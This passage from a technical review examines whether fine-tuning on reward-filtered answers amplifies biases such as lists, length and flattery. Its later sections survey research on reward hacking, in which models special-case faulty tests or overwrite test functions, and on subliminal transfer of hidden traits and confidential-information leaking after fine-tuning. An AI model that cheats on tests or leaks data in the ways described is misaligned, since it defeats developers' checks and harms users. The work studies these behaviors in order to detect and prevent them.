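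Something similar could happen in fine-tuning. Words such as "steps", "ways" and "tips" in a prompt might each make a list slightly more likely in the filtered data. A model that overweighted all of them would write too many lists on prompts that contain several. Early stopping would then cause overshoot on those prompts, contrary to the simple picture with one adjustable number. But the loss penalizes such an error in the average rate. When a logistic classifier with an adjustable constant term minimizes cross-entropy, its average predicted probability equals the category's share of the training data, for the same reason that adjusting τ brought the two rates together above. This overweighting should therefore be strongest when data is scarce or training is short.

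In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derive formulas for the test error of a simplified neural network trained on two groups of examples. They measure amplification as the gap in error between the groups when one model learns from both, divided by the gap when each group has its own model. This ratio can exceed 1 even if the groups are the same size and the data contains no misleading correlations.

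In most of their settings, models with more parameters than training examples amplified the gap, and the amplification grew with training before leveling off. Models with fewer parameters than examples tended to reduce the gap. Very short training left the ratio near 1. Subramonian and colleagues also trained an image network on red and green digits, with wrong labels on 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. A single network had similar error rates on both colors, while separate networks for each color had noticeably different error rates, so joint training reduced the gap, as the theory predicted.

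These results concern differences in error, not how often a feature appears, so they provide no estimate for lists or flattery. They still give reason to doubt simple rules about amplification. More training removed the overweighting in Leino and colleagues' classifiers but increased amplification in Subramonian and colleagues' larger models. A controlled 2022 study of image classifiers also found that amplification varied with model size, dataset size and training time.

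### Forward and backward KL divergence

The direction of the KL divergence between the model and its training target also affects the outcome. Sessa and colleagues compare both directions in BOND, their method for training a model π to imitate the best-of-n distribution π_BoN.

- Forward KL, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), averages log π_BoN(y) − log π(y) over answers drawn by best-of-n. It becomes very large if π almost never produces something that best-of-n often returns. Minimizing it is the same as supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n answers.
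- Backward KL, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages log π(y) − log π_BoN(y) over answers drawn from π. It penalizes answers that best-of-n would rarely return, but does not directly penalize leaving good ones out. Minimizing it leads to a form of reinforcement learning.

A model that can match best-of-n exactly reaches zero on both forward and backward KL, and it produces lists at the same rate as best-of-n. When the model can't match it exactly, the two measures favor different approximations. Forward KL favors covering everything in the data, even if that means giving some probability to answers that best-of-n would not return, while backward KL favors concentrating on part of the best-of-n distribution.

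*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, works out an extreme case in which the target is a mixture of separate components and the model can represent only one. Backward KL then equals −log of that component's share, so it is lowest for the largest component. Such a model would use lists in every answer if 60% of the best-of-n answers had them, and in none if 28% did. Sampling at low temperature produces the same pattern, but here it comes from training.

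Sessa and colleagues trained a news summarization model toward a best-of-8 target, using each direction of KL alone and an equal mixture of the two. The reward model ranked the summaries lowest when training used forward KL alone. This fits the idea that supervised training on best-of-n answers undershoots what the scorer rewards, although they did not report the rates of individual features.

For filters that only accept or reject answers, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls the ideal target the filtered model, which is the original model restricted to accepted answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Training can directly minimize forward KL to this target, but not backward KL, which is infinite for any model that gives a rejected answer even a tiny probability, as ordinary language models do. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches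 the filtered model as the penalty weakens, but only if the model being trained is flexible enough.

Dymetman's example with five possible answers shows what can go wrong otherwise. The filter accepts three of them, and the filtered model gives these probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. Suppose only the third accepted answer contains a list. One candidate policy stays close to the filtered model, writes lists 33% of the time and passes the filter 93% of the time. Another writes lists 88% of the time and passes 98% of the time. When the weight on the KL penalty is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the reinforcement learning objective, even though the filter treats all accepted answers the same, with or without lists.

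Reward-filtered fine-tuning uses forward KL, so it doesn't amplify biases in this way. Methods that add a reinforcement learning term, such as BOND, may do so.

### Feedback within a long answer

During training, a model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a kept answer. When it generates an answer, it predicts from its own preceding tokens, including any mistakes, so a small error can grow over the course of the answer.

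Suppose that in the filtered data, a section contains a list 10% of the time if the previous section had none and 60% of the time if it had one. In long answers, about 20% of sections then contain lists. A model that overestimates both probabilities by 2 points will reach 24%, and one that underestimates both by 2 points will reach 16%. The error doubles in either direction because a list in one section makes a list in the next more likely.

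Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this kind of drift in pretrained models with up to 72 billion parameters. As the models continued a human-written text, their choices became less predictable, while their loss on the human continuation stayed roughly flat. Using a larger model reduced the drift very little on ordinary prose. At the rate that their theory predicts for stories, reducing the error tenfold would take about 10 billion times as much data. The models' output became more disordered in general, rather than showing more of any particular feature. Instruction tuning had the opposite effect, and the largest tuned models became too predictable. The paper therefore shows that small errors compound, but not that a model will produce more and more lists or flattery.

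The cross-entropy argument still applies to whole answers, so a model that drifts toward too many lists can still be improved. The correction would require predicting, at each token, how the rest of the answer is likely to turn out. Cao and colleagues prove that a correction based on such predictions could remove the drift without raising the loss, but their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and candidate token. The problem should be milder when the kept answers came from the model itself, since they resemble its later output more closely than human text does.

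### Prompts outside the filtered data

The loss does not directly constrain the model's behavior on prompts that the filtered data does not cover. The model uses the same weights for all prompts, so its behavior on uncovered prompts depends on how training on the covered ones affects it.

Suppose the filtered set contains only how-to questions, and training on it raises the model's rate of lists on those questions from 30% to 40%. This multiplies the odds of a list by about 1.56. If the model has learned a general tendency to write lists, the same factor will apply to other questions, and those with a base rate of 10% will rise to about 15%, even though the training data contains no examples of them. If the model has learned to write more lists only for how-to questions, the others will stay at 10%.

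The indirect effects of fine-tuning can be far larger than this. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a dataset of harmless-looking examples with a hidden preference that raised a model's rate of choosing Ronald Reagan from 9.4% to 98%. Searching the data by keyword and by meaning did not reveal the preference in advance. Some side effects were in the opposite direction. For example, one model became less likely to choose New York City even after training on normal data. The researchers did not select these examples with a reward model, so the experiment shows how far fine-tuning can shift behavior, not how often reward filtering does so. Metaphors about goblins later spread through the answers of OpenAI's models during more ordinary training.

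When a bias spreads to prompts unlike any in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model's rate of bias should be compared with the original model's rate on the same prompts. The data has no rate for comparable prompts that the model could exceed, so this spread is not strictly amplification beyond the data.

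## Measured rates in training data and in model outputs

In theory, a fine-tuned model can show a bias less often than its training data, as often, or more often, so only measurement can show which happens. The design of the comparison is important because a mismatch in prompts or sampling settings can easily look like amplification.

### What a sound measurement needs

To test whether fine-tuning amplifies a scorer's bias toward lists beyond its level in the data, a researcher can randomly split the prompts into training and test halves and run the same filter on both. Only the kept answers from the training half go into fine-tuning. The researcher then measures all three rates on the test prompts that have kept answers, using those answers for the data rate.

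All three rates come from the same prompts, so a different mix of questions can't explain a gap between them. Testing on prompts held back from training also rules out memorization as the reason for a match.

The candidates and both models' answers should also be sampled at the same stated temperature, since temperature alone can change a rate. They should have the same length limit too, because a longer answer has more places where a list could start.

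The last requirement is a control model, fine-tuned on randomly chosen answers from the same pool. It shows the effect of fine-tuning without selection by the scorer. The figures here are again invented.

| | Filtered answers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lists in the training data | 28% | 20% |
| Lists in the fine-tuned model's answers | 35% | 24% |

The first model exceeds its data by 7 points, and the control exceeds its own data by 4. About 4 of the 7 points would therefore have occurred whichever answers the scorer picked, perhaps because training gave too much weight to weak cues in the prompts. Only the other 3 or so depend on the scorer's choices. A control's rate can also fall, as in Africa and Mani's experiment, where sycophancy decreased slightly after training without selection.

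The control needs the same prompts and training settings as the filtered run. If it included prompts that the filter had dropped, the two training sets would differ in their prompts as well as their answers. Matching the number of answers may not be enough either. If the scorer favors long answers, the filtered model trains on more text per prompt.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap between rates near 28%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 7,900 independent answers in each group. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reason in fewer tokens and accounted for this dependence by resampling whole problems, not single answers, when computing confidence intervals. But Lorup ran each round of training only once, so the intervals leave out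 any variation between training runs.

### Image classifiers in 2022

Much of the early evidence on amplification comes from image classifiers. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built a task in which they controlled the bias. They took standard sets of small images and randomly split the object categories into a positive and a negative half. They then inverted some of the images so that inversion, which is unrelated to what an image shows, correlated with the label, and trained networks to tell the halves apart.

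At one setting, Hall and colleagues inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so about 80% of the uninverted images were positive. A network that labeled 85% of the uninverted images and 15% of the inverted images as positive would have amplified the bias by 5 percentage points. They measured amplification on test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images, and averaged most results over 20 random splits of the categories.

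Networks consistently amplified the bias when the correlation was of intermediate strength. The amount depended on several things:

- **Capacity.** Amplification was lowest at a medium capacity and rose on either side, whether the researchers varied the number of layers (from 8 to 110), the width of the layers or the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They suspect that small networks rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones use it in addition to the object to become more confident. The weight decay that minimized amplification was almost three times the one that gave the best accuracy.
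- **Overconfidence.** Among larger networks, amplification rose along with the gap between confidence and accuracy. Among small networks, it fell as that gap grew.
- **Amount of data.** Cutting the training set at first increased amplification. With very little data it fell again, probably because the networks no longer learned the correlation at all.
- **Ease of recognizing the group.** In a separate experiment, each picture was a blend of two images, one that determined the label and one that marked the group. When the group image was faint, the networks showed less bias than the data. As it became the more visible of the two, amplification rose and eventually turned positive.

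The last result also helps explain why networks amplified the bias most early in training, when they had learned to spot inversion but not yet the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the networks predicted inversion and the object marked the group, early training reduced the bias instead.

These results are now mainly of historical interest for text generation. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the measure counted only each network's top label. As with Leino and colleagues' classifiers, this can exaggerate a majority in a way that sampling at temperature 1 does not. In Subramonian and colleagues' later theory of errors, model size and training time also matter. The finding about easy cues may still apply to text generation. "How do I" is easier to detect in a prompt than whether a list would help the reader, so a briefly trained model might use lists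 too often whenever a prompt contains those words.

### When mismatched prompts look like amplification

Hall and colleagues could rule out a mismatch between training and test inputs because they created both, but researchers who study a finished generator often can't. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) showed how much such a mismatch can matter in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. For 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in images made by the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion with the share in its training images. They defined amplification as |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images.

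Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. This apparent amplification disappears when the comparison is limited to training images whose captions did not mention gender, where the share of women was also 10%. Those images are the closer match because the prompts used to generate images never mentioned gender, while more than half of the training captions did. Captions also mentioned gender more often when it was unusual for the job. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for images of women stated the gender, compared with 30% for men.

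Across all occupations, the measured amplification shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike.

| Training images used for comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest in meaning to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| All captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

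About half of the 4.35 points came from one of the four prompt wordings, "A portrait photo of". The 0.68 is small but statistically distinguishable from zero, and it rises to 2.05 for captions without gender words. The 0.68 is best read as a lower bound because the model had trained on the same captions. The study therefore shows that most of the original 12.57 points came from how the comparison was made, but it does not establish whether the model amplifies slightly on new prompts.

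In text, a request for a particular format can have the same effect as a gender word in a caption. Suppose 20% of the training prompts ask for a single paragraph and their answers contain no lists, while 35% of the answers to the other prompts contain a list. Lists then appear in 28% of all training answers. On a test set without format requests, a model that had copied its data exactly would write lists in 35% of its answers and appear to amplify by 7 points.

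The choice of test prompts can also greatly change the apparent size of an effect. Lorup's shortened model used 61% as many tokens as the original on some sets of problems but 80% as many on competition mathematics, where both models often needed their full token budget.

### Twenty-four features of style

This kind of mismatch affects a broad survey of language models' style. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) counted 24 features in the output of 13 existing models and four small ones trained for the study. On average across the existing models, headers appeared about 169 times as often as in the baseline text, and numbered lists about 19 times as often. Hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" appeared 83% as often, and semicolons 3% as often.

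The baseline was 100,000 documents from the Pile or Dolma, two general collections of text for training language models. The outputs were answers to 15 essay-style requests, such as one for a detailed analysis of remote work, sampled at temperature 0.7. Essays on set topics differ from a random mix of documents, and the paper attributes the extreme ratios mainly to this shift in context. Even a model that wrote such essays exactly as people do would have shown large "amplification" by this measure.

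The choice of baseline can determine the result. The highest ratio in the study, about 2,097, was for headers in the outputs of OLMo-1B-Instruct, a small model whose baseline was Dolma. Headers are roughly 800 times more common in the Pile sample than in the Dolma sample, so the same outputs would have had a ratio of about 2.6 against the Pile.

Mahapatra also compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions, two of which had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The figures are averages of the ratios over the features.

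| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The data can't support the paper's conclusion, drawn from the p-values, that this later training does not make the divergence worse. In three of the four pairs the average more than doubled, and the lack of significance probably reflects the large variation in the ratios between features. Headers alone account for more than 80% of OLMo-1B-Instruct's average. Showing that two models are alike requires an equivalence test, such as the one Lorup used for accuracy, which succeeds only if all plausible differences fall within a margin chosen beforehand.

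Even a decisive result would not show whether fine-tuning on filtered data amplifies the scorer's biases beyond the data, because the comparison uses general text as its baseline and doesn't measure the rate in the answers used for fine-tuning. The Mistral pair also compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned model, so some of the change may not come from tuning.

### Direct comparisons

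Answer length provides the most direct evidence because a program can count tokens. Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured it in the original model, the filtered data and the fine-tuned model. For each math question, they sampled 16 answers and kept the shortest correct one, then fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept. This filter is deliberately biased toward short answers, so amplification would mean that the fine-tuned model's answers are even shorter than those in the training data.

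Averaged over five models, answers instead shrank from 242 to 214 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 480 to 433 on the harder MATH set. Across the study's methods of making short training data, shorter data led to shorter answers, but the fine-tuned models' answers were still longer on average than those in the training data.

Munkhbat and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to wrong answers. The filter had removed these from the training data, but the fine-tuned models still produced them, and they tended to be long. The gap narrowed when the researchers counted only correct answers. A model can therefore learn to be almost as brief as its data allows and still write longer outputs on average, because more of its answers are wrong.

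The questions probably contribute too. The filter dropped every training question on which all the attempts failed, and these questions are likely to need longer answers, but the test set did not exclude them. A control trained on a random correct answer to each question would show how much of the shortening comes from the preference for short answers and how much from training only on correct ones.

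Lorup's experiment has a more extreme mismatch. In each of two rounds, the model drew four answers per problem within a budget of about 8,000 tokens, and Lorup kept the two shortest that were correct and complete. The final model averaged 9,800 tokens per answer on a development set, down from 16,000 for the original. Its average answer was still longer than any sampled answer in its training data could have been. This comparison is a poor measure of how well the model learned to be brief, because the budget had limited the training data to problems the model could solve quickly.

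How much the output can change also depends on the original model. When Lorup applied the same recipe to Olmo-3-7B-Think, which already wrote much shorter answers, the number of tokens fell by only 1–4%.

*Balancing the Budget* (2025), which compares supervised and preference-based fine-tuning, reports answer lengths for the training data and for the model before and after supervised fine-tuning on math answers. The original model averaged 289 characters per answer, and the training data averaged 457. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the model averaged 426, which closed 82% of the gap. The figures come from only 50 test questions, so the remaining gap could be noise. DPO applied directly to the original model produced answers that averaged 568 characters, longer than the training data, and often rambled.

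In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied a different feature, branching, in which a reasoning model drops its current line of thought to try another. They collected solutions to the same roughly 500,000 math problems from two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and kept only those with correct final answers. In samples from the two datasets, a language model classified 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's as branching. Its labels matched those of human experts on 92.5% of the steps the experts checked.

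The researchers then trained a copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on each dataset. The probability that one branching step follows another was 0.53 in the DeepSeek-R1 data and 0.34 in the gpt-oss-120b data, a gap of 19 percentage points, or 56% in relative terms. The gap between the two trained copies was 12% on problems from a 2024 competition. The 12% could be percentage points or a relative difference, but either way the copies differed less than their training data did.

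This design avoids part of the prompt problem, because harder test problems would tend to affect both copies. But it measures how well a difference between two datasets carries over to the copies, not whether either copy exceeded the rate in its own data. And the difference came from the models that wrote the solutions, because the filter checked only final answers.

| Comparison | Original model | Training data | Fine-tuned model |
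|---|---|---|---|
| Munkhbat and colleagues: relative length | 100% | Shorter than the fine-tuned model's answers | 87% (GSM8K), 90% (MATH) |
| *Balancing the Budget*: characters per answer | 289 | 457 | 426 |
| Li, Xi and colleagues: gap in repeated branching | Not applicable | 19 points | 12% |

In all three comparisons, models showed less of the feature after supervised fine-tuning than their training data did. This is weak evidence against routine amplification, at least for length and branching. In the two studies that filtered for correct answers, the training problems were probably easier than the test problems. This difference could hide it if a model had become too brief relative to its data. None of the comparisons covers flattery or hedging, and none used a reward model as the scorer.

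Zhang and colleagues used reward models in their experiment with bold text and lists, and a small extension would allow a full comparison of the rates in the data and in the model's outputs. They have best-of-n picks for about 2,800 prompts. A researcher could fine-tune a model on the picks for half of the prompts and count the lists in its answers to the other half. With one answer per prompt, this test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 percentage points between the two rates. Fine-tuning a second model on randomly chosen answers would provide a control.

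## When the unwanted behavior grows although the filter removed it

If a filter removes every answer that shows an unwanted behavior, the behavior's rate in the training data is zero. By the strict definition, any trace of it in the fine-tuned model is then amplification beyond the data, even if training reduced it by 90%. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original is more informative. In one experiment, the behavior became more common than it was in the original model, although one would expect training on only good answers to make it rarer or at worst leave it unchanged.

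### Training on honest answers only

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an August 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, describes teaching a model to cheat with examples that contained no cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the model can pass every test only by cheating. It has to special-case, writing code that recognizes the faulty test's input and returns that test's incorrect answer.

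1. They generated answers under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They drew ten answers per problem, had an LLM judge flag the cheats, and kept one honest answer at random. If all ten were cheats, they dropped the problem.
3. They inspected the result by hand, which left 146 examples.
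4. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the system prompt, as if it had written the answers to the bare problem.

They call step 4 re-contextualization. In the comparison run, which they call standard training, the encouraging prompt stayed in the training examples.

On new problems from the same task, the re-contextualized model cheated significantly more often than the original, while standard training reduced cheating. The researchers then trained three other OpenAI models on the same answers from GPT-4o-mini.

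| Model | Cheating compared with the original model | Cheating compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Lower | Higher |
| GPT-4.1 | Lower | Higher |

The two GPT-4.1 models cheated at high rates before training. Training on honest answers lowered those rates, but by less than standard training did.

ariana_azarbal and colleagues also report that re-contextualized training on honest answers led to nearly as much cheating as standard training on cheats alone. This sounds more dramatic than it is. The prompts in that standard run asked for cheating, so the model could have learned to cheat only on request, as one reader of the post objected. When the researchers trained on cheats and removed the prompt, cheating rose the most.

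### Missed cheats and unusual problems

Cheats that the judge missed would be the simplest explanation, but they are an unlikely cause. The lead author read many of the examples, searched the reasoning for words like "incorrect" and "test", and found two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed, which were then removed. Even three cheats in 146 examples is only about 2%, far too low to raise the model's cheating rate if it was simply copying its data. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge, where the model picked between an honest program and a special-cased one.

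Another possibility is that the filter changed the mix of problems. If it dropped the ones where cheating comes naturally, the examples would come mostly from problems where a model might talk about the tests but has little reason to cheat. Drawing ten answers per problem limits this, because a problem is dropped only when the model cheats on all ten. That happens about 0.1% of the time for a problem on which the model cheats half the time, 3% for one on which it cheats 70% of the time, and 35% at 90%. So the filter removes mainly the problems where the model nearly always cheats. The reader who proposed this explanation gave an 80% chance that keeping one answer per problem would at least halve the effect on other models, not knowing that the researchers had already kept only one.

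### Reasoning that still concerns the tests

The filter checked only the final program, but each training example also contained the reasoning that led to it. An LLM judge found that 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. But of ten traces drawn at random, the lead author classed seven as innocent, one as borderline and two as suspicious.

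Training on such traces could raise the rate of cheating even though they all end honestly. Let m be the share of answers in which the model reasons with the aim of passing the tests, and h the chance that it cheats when it reasons that way. If it never cheats otherwise, its rate of cheating is m × h. Training pushes h toward zero, but also moves m toward its level in the data. The figures below are invented, except for the level of roughly a third that m moves toward.

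| | m | h | Cheating (m × h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cheating model before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Same model after training | 30% | 35% | 10.5% |
| High-cheating model before training | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Same model after training | 60% | 60% | 36% |

The researchers found that cheating doubled in one model and fell in the other, although both trained on the same honest answers. This pattern requires m to change faster than h, which is plausible. In the published samples, the reasoning is several sentences long and the program is often only two or three lines, so most of the tokens the model trains on are reasoning. A reader also suggested that the model's existing habits were weaker for reasoning than for final answers, and so easier to change.

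The account is consistent with the argument that a model which fits its data perfectly has the same rates as the data. With enough examples and training, h would reach zero and the cheating would stop. A short run on 146 examples is far from that point. One reader guessed that longer training would eventually bring the cheating rate below where it started, and the researchers could test this with little compute.

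*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (ICML 2026), a follow-up paper by an overlapping group, supports the idea that the mismatch between the two prompts matters. The researchers reversed the mismatch by generating answers under a prompt that discouraged cheating and training on them under one that allowed it. On programming problems with one faulty test, they selected answers by the number of tests passed, which rewards cheating. Ordinary fine-tuning on the selected answers raised cheating to as much as 33%. With the reversed prompts, cheating was about 11%, and more than 53% of solutions were correct.

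### Hidden traces of the generating model

The remaining explanation is that the answers carried traces of the encouraging prompt that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that this can happen and named the effect subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends their work. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt that tells it, for example, to love owls, and then continues sequences of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the sequences without the system prompt. The student then often names the owl when asked for its favorite animal.

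As in the experiment with honest programs, researchers generate data under a prompt that encourages some behavior, filter out visible signs of that behavior, and train without the prompt.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. ariana_azarbal and colleagues tested whether this could explain their result by training other models on their data from GPT-4o-mini. The data raised cheating, relative to standard training, in three other models as well, so hidden traces specific to GPT-4o-mini cannot fully explain the increase. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal transfer may still explain part of it.

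Work from 2026 makes the test somewhat less decisive. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. They also discuss phantom transfer, a variant in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a judge removes every answer that hints at the preference. Phantom transfer works between models, but follow-up studies attribute it to subtle clues in the text that people and LLM judges can often spot when they look for them. If so, it's closer to the suspicious reasoning above than to number sequences.

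*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a mechanism in which the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior. The student would then learn to reproduce the vector because doing so makes the teacher's outputs easier to predict. Traits that researchers could not induce by steering, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, did not transfer either. The vectors helped predict text from the model they came from more reliably than text from another model, which would explain why transfer between models is weaker.

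*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared different teachers of a single trait and found that students picked up more of the preference from teachers that showed it more strongly. Adding how well the trait could be steered as a second predictor explained only 0.3 percentage points more of the variance. This is compatible with the earlier result, which compared traits rather than teachers. The effect also extends to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on ordinary answers from a copy of itself that had practiced the task.

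Whether a student model picks up a hidden trait depends heavily on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. Feng and colleagues dispute this. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student all of whose weights were trained did so 3% of the time. But penalties on large weight changes also produced strong transfer in large adapters that otherwise barely picked up the trait, and full fine-tuning produced it given far more data. The common factor seems to be regularization, meaning anything that restricts how freely a model can fit its data. A developer therefore can't assume that a penalty that makes a model undershoot a visible feature,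 such as lists, also protects against hidden ones.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to the 146 programs. The experiments with number sequences took thousands of examples even under favorable conditions, so a purely hidden effect from so few programs seems doubtful. But programs are much more closely related to cheating on tests than numbers are to owls, so fewer examples might be enough. The amount of regularization is also unknown, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

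### The missing ablations

Readers of the post asked for several ablations, which are repeat runs with one ingredient removed:

- train on the programs alone, without the reasoning;
- have another model rewrite the reasoning, or leave the reasoning tokens out of the loss;
- select honest answers whose reasoning does not mention the tests;
- train for much longer, or start from a model that cheats 90% of the time.

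The lead author predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models, which amounts to guessing that the other models depend more on the visible reasoning. In a later comment on another group's experiment, ariana_azarbal wrote that suspicious reasoning and subliminal learning probably both contribute, and that nobody had fully separated them. Stronger filters on the reasoning had reduced misalignment in that experiment but had not eliminated it. A version of the experiment that uses the programs alone still appears to be missing.

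The closest substitute is Dixit's (2026) *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*. Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an AI agent's work, containing only tool calls and their results, with no reasoning. Some of the calls were harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process. Gemini then removed the harmful steps. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the original and filtered records separately and measured how often each resulting model leaked confidential information in a test scenario.

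| Training data | Leaking |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps included | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. The records contained no reasoning, so effects of this kind don't require suspicious reasoning. Gemini and Llama are different models, so the cause is also unlikely to be traces that only a copy of the teacher can pick up. Dixit suggests that the choice and order of the remaining tool calls may pass on the tendency.

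The result is weaker evidence about cheating than it first appears. Leaking is not the behavior that Gemini removed, so the rise in leaking is a side effect on a different task. The main evaluations also used only one prompt each. More than half of the rise, 10.9 of 20 points, also occurred with records that were harmless from the start, so only the other 9 points or so depend on having asked for harmful actions. Removing steps from a harmful record also differs from keeping a record in which the agent behaved well throughout.

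### Screening that did work

Screening has curbed cheating in other experiments, including a benchmark of ways to prevent it during reinforcement learning. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on difficult programming problems with a loophole that let the model define its own version of the function that ran the tests. Before this training, the model used the loophole to pass a wrong solution in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps without any safeguard, it did so in about 79%. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but overwrote the tests anyway.

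The researchers then tried two remedies, screening flagged answers out of each update and penalizing them with a lower reward. With a perfect detector, screening held cheating to 0.9% and the penalty held it to about zero.

This experiment differs from the one with honest programs in several ways. No prompt encouraged cheating, and the model trained under the same prompts that it answered. It started from a cheating rate near zero. It also trained on fresh answers throughout, at least 50,000 in all, rather than on a fixed set of 146 examples. If its reasoning had drifted toward cheating, the resulting cheats would have shown up in the next batch, where the detector could remove them, which is not possible with a fixed set.

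A milder version of the same problem still appeared under perfect screening. Answers that tried to overwrite the tests but also solved the problem counted as good, and they became more common during training. Cheating itself also rose slowly. The penalty runs had few or no such increases. As with reasoning about tests, the filter had removed the cheats but kept a habit that tends to accompany them.

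Imperfect detectors made the difference larger. When an LLM judge did the screening, two of three runs ended with substantial cheating. Across all detectors, cheating rose above 20% in four screened runs and one penalized run. Outcomes varied a lot between runs with the same settings, so these counts are only a rough guide.

Filtering before supervised fine-tuning can also help. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) used math and programming problems with a loophole in the prompt, and removed answers suspected of cheating from the data for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. This reduced cheating and raised true accuracy more than the other remedies tested, although only 88% of the kept answers passed a check for genuine solutions. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how cheating emerges, recommends filtering the data in advance where feasible and using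 a penalty otherwise.

### Ordinary reward filtering

In ordinary reward-filtered fine-tuning, the model writes its candidates under the same prompts it will train on, so the filter tends to make suspicious reasoning rarer. The low-cheating model in the example above reasons about passing the tests in 10% of its answers and cheats in half of those. If a filter removes the cheats, such reasoning remains in 5 of every 95 answers, or about 5.3%. Both m and h fall in the data, so this account gives no reason to expect more cheating. The increase in the experiment depended on candidates from a prompt that had made such reasoning much more common. ariana_azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

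The finding applies more directly to some real pipelines. Developers sometimes generate candidates under a detailed system prompt, then remove that prompt before training so that the model learns to behave as if it were always there. If the prompt stresses high scores or pleasing the user, filtering the final answers may not remove its influence. Candidates from other models, as in *RubricHub*, can introduce habits that the scorer doesn't measure. If the scorer receives only the final answer, as many automatic checkers do, the reasoning is left unfiltered.

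How the filter removes bad answers also matters. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on equal parts bad medical advice and harmless chat, which made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Epifano then either deleted some of the bad advice or replaced it with correct answers to the same questions.

| Change to the bad advice | Bad advice in the data | Misaligned answers |
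|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28.5% |
| Quarter deleted | 43% | 26.8% |
| Half deleted | 33% | 26.3% |
| Quarter corrected | 38% | 19.5% |
| Half corrected | 25% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad advice worked better than deleting half of it, even though correction left a larger share of bad advice in the data. So that share alone doesn't predict the outcome. A model trained to cheat on its reward showed a similar difference, but the difference didn't meet the stricter criterion Epifano had set in advance. Best-of-n usually works like correction, because it replaces a rejected answer with a better one to the same prompt, whereas a threshold that discards the whole prompt works like deletion. Developers trying to remove a behavior therefore have a reason to draw more candidates for a difficult prompt before discarding it.

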